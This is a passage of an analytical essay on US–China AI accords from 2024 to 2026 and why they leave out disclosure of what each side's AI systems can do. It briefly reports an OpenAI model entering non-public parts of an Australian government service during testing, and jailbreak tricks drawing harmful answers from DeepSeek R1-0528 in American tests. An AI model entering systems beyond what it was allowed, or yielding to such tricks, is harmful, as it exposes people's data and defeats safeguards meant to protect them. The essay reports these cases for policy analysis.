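# What US–China AI risk accords lose by leaving out capability disclosure

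## What have the United States and China agreed about AI, and what do the accords leave out?

The United States and China began official talks on artificial intelligence in Geneva in May 2024, and by late November 2026 they had reached a few understandings. Officials on both sides describe the two countries as the leading AI powers. They have given several reasons for talking: powerful AI models could reach terrorists or criminals, AI could escape human control, and one government could misread what the other's systems are doing.

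Most of the US–China accords on AI consist of a few sentences in a government statement. One exists only in officials' spoken remarks, and none is a treaty. The two governments promise to keep humans in charge of certain decisions, hold a dialogue and open an emergency line. As far as published texts and official statements show, neither has agreed to tell the other what its AI systems can do, though they may have exchanged more in private.

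### Intent, practice and capability

The simplest commitment two rivals can make in an agreement is to declare what each will or will not do. In November 2024, then US President Joe Biden and Chinese leader Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. An intent-only accord consists of such declarations of intent, without any information that would let the other side check them.

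Governments can also agree on a procedure, such as a hotline, a notice after an accident or a shared way of testing. For example, the channel for AI incidents that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 gives each government a way to reach the other in an emergency. An accord that covers only procedures reveals nothing about what either side's systems can do.

Capability disclosure means telling the other government what one's AI systems can do, or what computing resources and training runs (the long computations in which models learn from data) were used to build them. The public record of US–China dealings contains no example. A hypothetical one would be Beijing telling Washington that a Chinese company's newest model had broken into a well-defended computer network during a test, with no human help.

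An incident report can also reveal a capability. If Washington used the channel to report that an American AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, had broken into a Chinese network, Chinese officials would learn that the agent was able to do it. But they would learn this only after the break-in, whereas a threshold notice, a message that a system has reached a defined level of dangerous ability, would come before any harm.

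### From Geneva to Beijing, 2024 to May 2026

The Geneva meeting was a conversation between officials, and no second round followed. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from the newsletter aisafetychina, its main result was the agreement on nuclear weapons later that year.

The 2024 agreement is only a statement of intent. It covers the decision to use a nuclear weapon but leaves open how much AI a military may build into the warning and command systems that inform that decision. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. He wants the two countries to add detailed, operational frameworks for assessing and controlling the risk, and to extend the agreement to other nuclear powers. Neither government has published such a framework.

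The two countries then went more than two years without an official AI dialogue. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, found this remarkable because the technology was moving so fast and incidents were multiplying (*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026).

The next agreement came out of President Donald Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May 2026. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, announced that the two presidents had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. His statement, carried in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), referred to developing and governing AI for the benefit of humanity but gave no agenda. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the same summit does not mention AI. It covers 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion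 a year in farm purchases, rare earths, beef and poultry, and two new boards for trade and investment. The document was plainly meant for readers interested in trade, so the omission need not mean that Washington thought the AI agreement worthless, but it left the American half of the agreement resting on what Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters.

Bessent counted talks on "AI protocols" among the three most important achievements of the visit. He described their aim as stopping powerful models from spreading to non-state actors, a much narrower purpose than Guo's. He expected talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but aisafetychina noted that China had not confirmed this timetable. The timetable slipped, and by July talks were planned for September, before Xi's visit to the United States, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly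 set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). The May agreement is therefore a minimal practice-only accord, since the two countries promised only to talk and agreed on no subject more specific than AI.

### The dialogue and the incident channel of September 2026

Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, four days before Trump and Xi held talks at the White House. The American side proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Bessent explained that the two leading AI powers should move "from opaque to more transparency", according to Business Standard's *US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026). No official statement of the period comes closer to the language of disclosure, but the proposed mechanism covered incidents rather than capabilities.

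The Chinese account of the same day gave less detail. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a Xinhua report, had one sentence on AI, which said that the teams had discussed it. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the negotiators had kept US chip export controls out of the talks and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal.

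It accepted something like it within the week. The White House published its version late on Friday 25 September and China's State Council, the country's cabinet, followed on Saturday. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) printed the two passages together:

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the forum | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
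| Status | the two countries "established" it | the two sides agreed on its establishment |
| Purpose | to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Emergencies | agreement to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | agreement to establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |

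The passages are so similar that officials probably settled the wording together. The White House wrote that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, but the State Council kept writing "AI". Since the American administration uses the new term for the same technology, the two passages seem to have the same scope. The word "next" implies that an earlier exchange had already taken place, presumably in New York on 20 September.

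The American proposal was for notification of incidents that could affect national security. The published agreement is instead for a communication channel for incidents, without specifying what kind. The channel provides a way to send a notice, but neither text contains a duty to send one.

The governments also did not publish a definition of an incident. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) noted that the fact sheet lacked one, and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it was also unclear what kinds of notification each side would give. By mid-November, public materials still did not specify who would staff the channel, what would trigger a message or what the recipient should do next, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain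 Unclear* (2026).

In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, a model belonging to the American company OpenAI entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached any individual patient's records. If the service had been Chinese, the September texts would not have settled whether Washington owed Beijing a message, whether it was due on the day of the intrusion or once the company had worked out what happened, or whether it had to describe the model. According to an EconoTimes summary of his article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Christopher LaRoche warned that without shared criteria for notices and responses, one country could mistake a technical event for an attack.

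Both elements of the September agreement cover only practices. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported that Xi spoke at the White House of keeping AI "always under human control", while Trump had announced beforehand that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and claimed that China's position was the same. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, ruled out any move from dialogue towards global governance, which suggests how far the American side then wished to go.

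### What Bessent added in November

On 10 November, a week before the leaders were due to meet again, Bessent gave the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York the fullest official description so far of what the dialogue might do. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". He expected a similar exchange on keeping human judgment in command, and described the incident channel as a direct way for the governments to alert each other to serious incidents.

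In his speech, Bessent described an exchange of methods for evaluating AI models, not of the results. American officials could explain in detail how they test whether a model can plan a cyberattack, and Chinese officials could do the same, without either side disclosing how any model had performed. Bessent was also describing an expectation rather than a commitment, and the item rests on his account alone. EconoTimes noted that China's public summary of the dialogue did not list testing or human authority among its subjects.

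Some of these announcements repeat earlier commitments. The presidents agreed in May to hold a dialogue, and the White House said in September that it had been established. In November Bessent described it as newly launched, according to a paraphrase in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

### Shenzhen, 19 November 2026

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, around a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told the American business channel CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. His remarks, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, contain at least two different promises. One is that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. Another is that no "major military operation" should begin without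 human involvement.

A rule about any military decision would apply to a drone choosing a target, while a rule about major operations would not, provided that a person had ordered the campaign. "Involved" is also vague, since an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds is involved in some sense. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, raised this problem in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, saying that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless someone clearly defines which decisions humans must make.

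VOA reported that no written statement from the talks contains the understanding. In the Chinese version, which Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) takes from Xinhua, Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. This is compatible with Bessent's account, but the quoted words do not refer to military operations. The Shenzhen understanding is therefore intent-only, and weaker in form than the 2024 nuclear statement, which both presidents affirmed. Udinmwen observed on 28 November, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work.

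Trump made a further announcement at the White House on 20 November, telling reporters that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". He had been reluctant to add any in September, so he may have changed his mind. This statement of intent is hard to classify. Guardrails could be promises, procedures or limits that depend on disclosed facts, and KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report, found no details of what they would contain, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

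It is unclear whether the dialogue held its promised November session. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a date. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and officials may have treated conversations there as the session. Reuters, NPR and VOA described dealings between the two presidents in Shenzhen but mentioned no separate meeting of AI officials. The next obvious occasion to produce a text was the G20 summit in Miami in December, where The Straits Times expected Trump and Xi to meet for the fourth time that year. As of late November, neither government had published a definition of an incident, a written version of the military understanding or a draft of the guardrails.

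### What disclosure could contain

Nothing in this record is a capability disclosure, and most current proposals stop short of it too. They are useful groundwork, but almost all of what they cover is safety practice, such as testing models and reporting incidents. Before the May summit, Xiao Qian recommended technical exchanges on safety evaluation, joint or parallel exercises, and a way to communicate about incidents. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai favoured exchanges on incident reporting and testing methods, and warned that China would not join risk-assessment frameworks that the United States had defined alone. In the United States, Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, suggested starting with limited technical information that gives away nothing sensitive.

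Disclosure proper can be very small or very large. The steps below run from the least intrusive to the most.

1. **A threshold notice.** The two governments first define a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability, for instance in cyberattack or weapons design, that calls for extra safeguards. Each then tells the other when one of its systems has reached that level. The message can be a bare yes, with no model name, no score and no technical detail. It works only if both sides mean the same thing by yes, which is a good reason to want the exchange of testing methods that Bessent described.

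2. **Evaluation results.** Here a government hands over what its tests found: which tasks a model completed, how often, and with how much human help. The recipient can see how far a system lies above or below the threshold and how quickly successive models are improving. For an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, the other government can run the tests itself. Results therefore matter most for closed models, and above all for internal deployment, when a company uses a model in-house that outsiders may not know exists.

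3. **A computing inventory.** This is a list of advanced chips, data centres and large training runs. At present each side has to estimate the other's position. Bessent told CNBC that he thought the Chinese were "probably many years behind" in chips, which is an American judgment and not a Chinese declaration. An honest inventory would also have to include rented machines. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on advanced chips partly because of overseas data centres where Chinese entities can hire computing power. A first inventory could serve as a baseline declaration, the statement of holdings against which inspectors and later declarations are compared.

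4. **Access for inspectors.** People from the other country, or from a body that both trust, visit data centres, examine records or test models themselves. Up to this point the recipient has to take the sender's word, or check it through national technical means, a state's own satellites and intelligence services.

The steps are ordered by how much a government reveals, and a more intrusive step does not always answer the more important question. Washington might learn from a one-word threshold notice whether a particular Chinese model can attack a power grid, but it could not learn this from a full count of China's chips. Either government would have security and commercial reasons to resist even the notice.

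Without capability disclosure, each country might discover a dangerous system on the other side only through espionage or after it had done damage. If the two countries later agreed to inspections, inspectors could have no earlier figures to compare with what they found. A US president could also have no Chinese disclosures to show Congress and the public when asking them to support an accord with China.

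## Why do both governments keep capabilities out?

Neither government appears to have publicly explained why the AI accords contain no capability disclosure. China has a doctrine on military secrecy, which its officials and scholars developed for nuclear weapons when China was the much weaker side. American analysts reason from the position of a country that believes it is ahead and does not want to help a rival catch up. Applying either line of reasoning to the accords takes some inference.

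### Beijing's case for openness about intentions

In November 2025, China's State Council Information Office published *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, the government's third white paper on arms control. It was also China's first statement of nuclear policy since the rapid growth of its arsenal became public, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The Chinese white paper on arms control in the "new era"*. The Office wrote that each state should practise nuclear transparency voluntarily and in line with its own conditions, and that for now "transparency in intentions and policies is of the most practical significance". It offered China's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first as the best example. The chapter on nuclear policy does not give the number of China's warheads.

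American officials tend to see such a pledge as a poor substitute for information, because nobody can check it and China could drop it in a crisis. Witherspoon, Wichterman and Singh (2024), in *Modernizing Sino-U.S. Confidence-Building Measures*, a survey of Chinese views for the Carter Center, trace part of the disagreement to different ideas of trust. A language scholar told them that in Chinese thinking confidence-building measures result from trust, whereas Americans use them to create it. Wu Riqiang, an arms control specialist at Tsinghua University, has made the related point that once two countries stop being hostile, they may no longer need to know each other's capabilities. Western scholars answer that a state can build up its forces in secret while its stated policy remains friendly.

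Chinese writers also argue that transparency favors strong states. Liu Huaqiu, a former vice foreign minister, and Zheng Hua wrote in 1997 that it displays the power of strong states but exposes the vulnerabilities of weak ones. For example, suppose a country has 120 nuclear missiles and its enemy can find and destroy 100. If the enemy does not know the total, it cannot be confident that a first strike would prevent retaliation, and this doubt helps deter a strike. Declaring exact numbers and locations would remove that doubt. Wu cited the same imbalance in strength to argue against an American proposal for three-way arms control with Russia, when China had an estimated 290 warheads and the United States 3,800.

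This argument leaves room for some openness. In 2003 Li Bin, also of Tsinghua, distinguished between openness about strategy, the quality of weapons, their quantity, nuclear activities and site visits. By his account, China was open about strategy, often shared information on quality and readily allowed site visits, but relied on vagueness about quantity. Wu later listed four Chinese priorities for transparency, in this order: intentions, the history of the nuclear programme, capabilities and future plans. Li and Zhao (2016), who edited a book on Chinese nuclear thinking for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, judged that China had become more open about its nuclear policy and practices, though not systematically.

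If weakness is the real reason, China should disclose more as it grows stronger. In 2003, Li predicted that mobile missiles, which are harder to find, would reduce the need for vagueness about numbers. Two decades later, Witherspoon and colleagues found that this had not happened. Rust (2025) reports in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control* that Wu, writing in *International Security* in 2025, thought a more secure arsenal might bring a "new era" in which China felt able to join measures to reduce nuclear risk. China kept to voluntary transparency in the white paper, published a few months later. This could mean that secrecy has become a habit, or that Beijing still feels exposed, since it complains at length about American missile defences in the same document. Some analysts also suspect that China's stated reasons are simply convenient.

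China accepts a great deal of scrutiny of other weapons. By the end of 2024 it had received 701 inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, 508 of them at civilian industrial sites, according to China's State Council Information Office. It also supports a binding protocol with effective verification for the treaty on biological weapons, and it told several countries in advance about the long-range missile it fired into the Pacific in September 2024. The chemical treaty bans the weapon for every member, so an inspector at a Chinese factory should not find an arsenal on which China's security depends. The doctrine therefore seems to protect specifically those facts that would help a stronger rival defeat the forces China relies on.

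### How far Chinese writers carry this over to AI

The white paper's passage on military AI follows the nuclear pattern. It calls on states, especially major powers, to be prudent, and says that humans must keep control of weapons. It does not call on any government to disclose what its systems can do.

Chinese AI specialists are less uniform in their views. In Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, a collection from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, Sun Chenghao writes that mutual transparency will be hard to achieve soon for nuclear weapons and other key strategic capabilities because they are sensitive, verification is difficult and trust is lacking. He sees considerable room for the two countries to assess risks together in civilian AI. In the same collection, Qi Haotian worries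 that AI-driven reconnaissance could let the stronger side locate the weaker side's nuclear forces. This is the old argument about the survival of nuclear forces, with AI as the means of finding them. Qi does not argue there that a country should be vague about its AI models.

Xiao Qian does not defend ambiguity either, and one of her proposals comes close to capability disclosure. Besides a channel for accidents and cyber events, she wants the governments to be able to tell each other about "unexpected frontier model behavior". If a Chinese laboratory found during testing that its newest model could copy itself to outside computers, a message about the finding would warn the US government of a capability before it caused any harm. Xiao does not say whether the governments would have to report such a finding.

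The nuclear reasoning probably applies more strongly to computing power than to models. A Chinese declaration of advanced chips would show Washington how well its export controls were working. American officials could use the figure to tighten the rules whether it was low, which would show that the controls hurt, or high, which would show that chips were getting through. Many of China's leading models, by contrast, are open-weight, so their makers have already given up most of the secrecy that a government might want to protect. American government researchers have tested one of them, DeepSeek's R1-0528, without needing Beijing's consent. They found that it accepted malicious instructions 12 times as often as leading American models, and that standard tricks for getting round safety controls drew harmful answers 94 percent of the time, against 8 percent for comparable American models.

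The United States would therefore give up more by disclosing evaluation results, as long as its best models are closed and many of China's are open, while China would give up more by disclosing an inventory of its chips. Either side may also have military or in-house models that outsiders cannot test at all.

### What Washington would be giving away

American analysts have explained more fully than officials why sharing capability information is risky. The broadest risk is losing a lead. A country that reports what its best model can do shows its rival which abilities are within reach, and so where further work is likely to succeed. It is unclear whether this would speed up the race, but officials who want to stay ahead have little reason to test it.

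The fear of copying has grown as the gap between American and Chinese models has narrowed. Xiao describes the shock in Silicon Valley when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model close to the American frontier. People in Washington then argued over whether Chinese firms had "distilled" American models, meaning that they had trained their own models on the American models' answers. Bessent floated sanctions against Chinese AI companies, and China's commerce ministry accused the United States of double standards. Distillation requires only access to a model's answers, and test scores would be of little use for it. But the dispute has left American officials wary of disclosing anything they do not have to.

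Companies also hold much of the relevant knowledge. Xiao sees an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, in which firms, universities and specialist groups understand the most advanced models, while governments have the power to make policy and handle crises. To report on a model, either government would first have to get the facts from a developer with trade secrets to protect.

A third worry is that safety research can itself be dangerous. To test whether a model would help someone make a pathogen, testers have to write questions that draw out that knowledge. A full report of the test would contain a method for misusing the model, and perhaps some of the biology. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) makes the wider point that technology for making AI safer is often dual-use, meaning it also serves harmful or military purposes.

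RAND compares this with the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The United States shared knowledge of these locks with the Soviet Union because both countries benefited if neither side's weapons could go off without orders. Cooperation with China and Pakistan proved harder, even though circumstances tended to favour it, and RAND attributes this partly to a lack of earlier contact. The comparison supports starting an AI dialogue early, even a limited one. It is a weaker precedent for capability disclosure, because a country can explain how its locks work without revealing how many weapons it has.

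The strength of these objections depends on what is disclosed. Detailed evaluation reports carry a serious risk of teaching misuse, but a notice that only confirms a model has crossed a threshold carries almost none. The wish to protect a lead is a reason to withhold even that notice, since Beijing would learn from it that an American company had reached the threshold.

### Sharing the test and keeping the result

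Knight and Singer (2026) propose a way round these objections in *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, published in *Foreign Affairs*. They argue that Washington and Beijing should cooperate on how to look for risks but keep most of what they find to themselves.

The first subject is red teaming, in which a group attacks a model's safety controls to expose weaknesses. The two countries would discuss how to set up such exercises, how to use other AI models as the attackers, and how to test agents that write code or browse the internet. They would not share the specific tactics that work, because those might help a rival improve its own systems.

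Knight and Singer apply the same division to laboratory experiments. A government might place people with different levels of training in a secure facility and measure whether a model's help lets them make a dangerous compound faster or more accurately than published literature would. Officials could compare safety rules for such a study, and harmless substitutes for dangerous substances, without revealing how the experimenters got the model to help. They would also allow talks about safeguards outside the model, such as content filters and limits on use, but exclude anything that requires access to a model's inner workings.

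They think the 2024 Geneva meeting failed because Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent diplomats who were more concerned with foreign policy and chip controls. They also think China has less capacity to test for extreme risks, though it is building some. In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab evaluated 18 language models in seven areas of risk and identified biological and chemical dangers in most of them.

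Bessent's plan for exchanging best practices closely resembles this proposal, though he may have reached the idea independently. His plan has the same limit, because neither government would learn how the other's closed models had performed.

Methods and results are also harder to separate than the proposal suggests. A government that explains an elaborate test for some ability reveals that it takes that ability seriously. And when a model is open-weight, a government cannot keep the results to itself, as the American tests of DeepSeek show.

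### How much transparency a deal can bear

The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) give a more general account of why rivals hold back in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. Arming is expensive, so two states should often be better off agreeing to stop, yet they seldom do. Fear of cheating only partly explains this, because a state could prove its honesty by admitting inspectors. They argue that inspection also exposes other things, which can endanger the inspected state.

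The model has two states. State B may arm in secret, and state A watches it. A either makes B an offer or takes costly action against it, such as going to war, imposing sanctions or building up its own arms. B decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to invest in arms, though the investment may fail. If B stays closed, A relies on national technical means and has some chance of detecting the project. Opening up raises that chance, but it may also improve A's prospects in a conflict, because inspectors see military bases, weak points and people they might recruit.

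For a deal to work, then, A must be likely enough to catch B cheating to deter it, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. Under the security requirement, A must not learn so much that it would do better to break the deal and exploit what it knows. Agreement is possible only if some chance of detection is high enough to deter B and low enough to keep B safe.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, the deal is worth 100 points to B, and a secret weapons project would bring it 60. If A detects the project with probability *p* and then ends the deal, B expects to lose 100 × *p* by cheating. B no longer expects to gain from cheating once 100 × *p* reaches 60, so A needs at least a 60% chance of detection.

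Suppose the deal is worth 50 points to A, and A's satellites and spies already give it a 30% chance of detection. Each further percentage point requires more openness from B, which also gives A military information. If that information is worth 1 point to A per percentage point, its total value reaches 50 when the chance of detection is 80%. Beyond that, A would rather exploit the information than keep the deal. If the information is worth 2 points per percentage point, the limit is 55%.

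| Invented case | Detection without B's help | Detection needed to deter cheating | Highest detection B can safely allow | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sees enough from outside | 65% | 60% | B need not open up | Deal without inspections |
| Openness reveals little else | 30% | 60% | 80% | Deal with inspections, at 60–80% |
| Openness reveals a great deal | 30% | 60% | 55% | No deal |

If inspections revealed nothing except cheating, there would be no upper limit on inspection, and a deal would be possible however tempting it was to cheat. Coe and Vaynman prove this in their full, many-round model, and their online appendix shows that the main results hold when both states can arm.

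Past arms control has depended partly on how risky governments thought inspections would be. Between the world wars, the great powers managed to limit large warships, which they could count through espionage, but not armies or air forces. During the Cold War, the superpowers agreed to inspections for the treaty on intermediate-range missiles once they thought the risks of openness were mild. Iraq, under inspection after 1991, had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because Saddam Hussein's government believed the United States would use them to help overthrow it. The obstruction made Iraq look guilty and contributed to the war of 2003.

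Other scholars had blamed domestic politics more. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks can block a deal mainly because neither side will accept inspections intrusive enough to satisfy them. Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), gives politics a larger role, arguing that uncertainty after a change of leader or during unrest can sometimes make agreement possible. The trade-off is therefore a strong but probably incomplete explanation for why arms control is rare.

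### From warships to software

The model's account of why detection is difficult fits AI well. Coe and Vaynman expect cyber weapons to be harder to limit than warships of similar effect, because warships are large and easy to tell apart from civilian ships. Limits are harder to monitor when a weapon is small, quick to make and easy to produce in many places. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, add that states do not want to restrict a technology's valuable civilian uses along with its military ones. For example, an AI model that finds software flaws can help a bank's security team or an attacker.

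Some parts of AI are nevertheless easier to watch than others. Coe and Vaynman contrast producing nuclear material, which happens slowly in a few large plants, with making a warhead from it, which can happen quickly at any of many military bases. A large training run in a data centre is more like producing the material, and adapting a finished model for attack is more like making the warhead. The trade-off should therefore be milder for an agreement about very large training runs than for one about everything a model might be used for.

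The security side of the model needs more adjustment. In Coe and Vaynman's account, openness harms B when A uses what it has learned in a conflict or an arms race, but A loses the benefits of the deal by doing so. B can also recover much of its protection by shutting the inspectors out again. Neither safeguard works well against copying. If American engineers learned a Chinese training method during an inspection, they could use it immediately without Washington breaking the agreement, and they would still know it after China expelled them.

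Copying adds a third condition, which the numbers above can illustrate. Take the case in which openness reveals little else and a deal is possible once detection reaches 60%. Suppose, again with an invented figure, that B loses 4 points from the know-how exposed by each percentage point of detection above 30%. At 60%, B would lose 120 points, more than the 100 that the deal is worth to it, and would refuse even if it felt perfectly safe from attack. At 1 point each, it would lose only 30 and could still accept. The outcome depends on how much a rival can copy from a given disclosure. A model's trained parameters give away nearly everything, but a score on an agreed test reveals very little about how anyone built the model.

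The trade-off would also differ between the two countries. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be less risky for a state with a free press and sites owned by civilian firms with no security role than for a state whose government conceals much of its affairs. This suggests that inspections would pose a greater security risk to China. American firms would have more to lose commercially, and those that work for the armed forces also hold military secrets.

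Finally, the model concerns agreements that limit arms, whereas the present US–China accords set no limits. A promise to talk, or to keep humans in control, contains no numerical ceiling for inspectors to check, so both governments can sign it without opening a laboratory or a data centre. This helps explain why they have found such accords easy to reach. It also makes disclosure harder to secure, because in the model B discloses in return for better terms from A, and so far neither Washington nor Beijing has offered the other anything for its secrets.

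## How much early warning is lost?

Warning time is the period between when a government learns of a dangerous AI capability and when someone could use it against the country. The government can use that time to get software repaired, warn power companies and ask its own laboratories whether their models can do the same. Suppose a ministry learns on 1 March that a foreign model can take over the control systems of waterworks, and criminals get hold of a comparable model on 1 September. The ministry has six months of warning, but it would have none if it first learned of the capability when a waterworks lost control of its pumps.

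Under the present accords, each government has to find out for itself what the other country's AI models can do. How much warning time it loses depends on how well it can do that. Beijing can do it very well for American commercial models, because the companies publish so much.

### The links in a warning chain

O'Brien and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, designed an early-warning system for AI after interviewing 66 people from government, industry, universities and civil society. They adapted a practice from computer security, in which someone who finds a software flaw reports it privately and allows time for a repair before the flaw becomes public. In their version, finders report dangerous abilities they discover in a model, a coordinator (preferably inside the US government) sorts the reports, and defenders act on them.

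In their invented example, a company finds partway through a training run that its model has become much better at breaking into critical infrastructure. It tells the coordinator, who passes the report to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA checks the result, is alarmed and alerts the National Security Council, while the company tightens security around the model. Federal agencies and the company then use the model to find and repair weak points. A year later, a hostile country builds a model of similar ability and attacks, with very little effect.

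This chain runs entirely inside the United States, and O'Brien and colleagues do not cover reporting systems in China. They suggest that Washington could tell other governments that might be affected, but they name only friendly groups, such as the Five Eyes intelligence partners.

A US–China accord with capability disclosure would make the warning chain longer: a capability appears in training, the developer tests for it, the developer's government learns the result, that government sends its rival a threshold notice, and the rival prepares its defences. An incident notice could come only after a model had broken into something.

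Under the original scheme, according to O'Brien and colleagues, defenders get extra time only if hostile actors do not know that the capability exists or cannot get a model that has it. Telling Beijing about the capability would end the secrecy, so the company would need to secure the model against theft first. However, American companies have lately been giving up that secrecy anyway by announcing what their models can do.

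### GPT-6 Astra: one day

A subtraction gives the warning time that a notice would add. Let *F* be the date on which a country faces a capability, *L* the date on which it learns of it without an accord, and *N* the date on which a notice would have arrived. Warning time is *F* − *L* without the notice and *F* − *N* with it, so the notice adds *L* − *N*. The date of the threat drops out, which is convenient because nobody knows it in advance. (The sum assumes that the notice does not itself change *F*, for example by making the recipient hurry to build the same thing.)

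OpenAI grades its models under its own Preparedness Framework. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal. On the evening of 6 August 2026, after several days of test results, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out this level for its coming model, GPT-6 Astra. It published this conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

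On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so. The company would not give a release date, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), but the rollout began on 3 September.

A foreign ministry that waited for confirmation therefore had two days before the rollout, while one that acted on the August statement had 27 days. If OpenAI had called Washington on the evening of 6 August, and Washington had told Beijing within the hour, *L* − *N* would have been one day. A duty to report the first worrying test result, before the company reached a conclusion, might have added a few more days.

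The rollout date only roughly indicates when anyone faced the capability. OpenAI at first reserved Astra's most advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers. In the company's tests of attempts to trick the model into forbidden cyber work, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Most criminals would probably have to wait until they could steal such a model or download an equally capable one. But an American agency could in principle have used Astra against China before the release, or even before the first announcement. There is no public evidence that one did, but Beijing may have had no warning time against that danger on any schedule.

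### Claude Mythos Preview: up to six weeks

Anthropic, another American developer, took longer to publish its findings on Claude Mythos Preview. Signs during training suggested that the model would be unusually capable, and for the first time the company held a 24-hour review before allowing wide use by its own staff. Internal use began on 24 February 2026, and six weeks later, on 7 April, Anthropic published a system card, a detailed account of the model's abilities and risks. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Mythos could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers by itself. Anthropic therefore gave access only to organisations that maintain important software, in a defensive programme called Project Glasswing.

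The period from 24 February to 7 April is 42 days. Anthropic does not date the test results that revealed the cyber ability, so a notice based on them might have gone out well into that period. A notice based on the early signs in training could have gone out before 24 February, though with much less to report.

| System | When Beijing could read about it | Early date for a notice | Warning time added |
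|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 August 2026 | 6 August 2026 | 1 day |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | 24 February 2026 | up to 42 days |
| A model that its developer never announces | when spies find it or someone uses it | the day of the test result | possibly many months |

The table leaves out leaks and espionage, which could have shortened the first two intervals.

The US government learned of Mythos before the public did. Anthropic said it had briefed senior US officials before launching Glasswing, including CISA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the government. Platformer reported this in *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*.

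Six weeks' notice would have helped Chinese defenders, but they would have needed far longer to finish securing their software. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic identifies the bottleneck as verifying flaws, reporting them to the right people and patching them. Around the time of the launch, 99 percent of the flaws that Mythos had found were still unpatched, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Notice alone would not have given China the list of flaws or access to the model, so its engineers would have known to look harder but would have had weaker tools. Chinese users also benefit from Glasswing without any notice, because a fix to a widely used browser protects them once they install it. Software made and used only in China would benefit least.

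A threshold notice might well have missed Mythos altogether. Anthropic says its decision to hold the model back was not based on its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rulebook for catastrophic risks. Under that policy, it assessed chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models (models that act against their developers' intentions) and the automation of research, and judged the overall danger to be low. Cyberattacks were not among the categories assessed. If the two governments had agreed to share only what crossed a company's own formal thresholds, Astra would have triggered a notice and Mythos probably would not have.

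### What an incident notice would have caught in July

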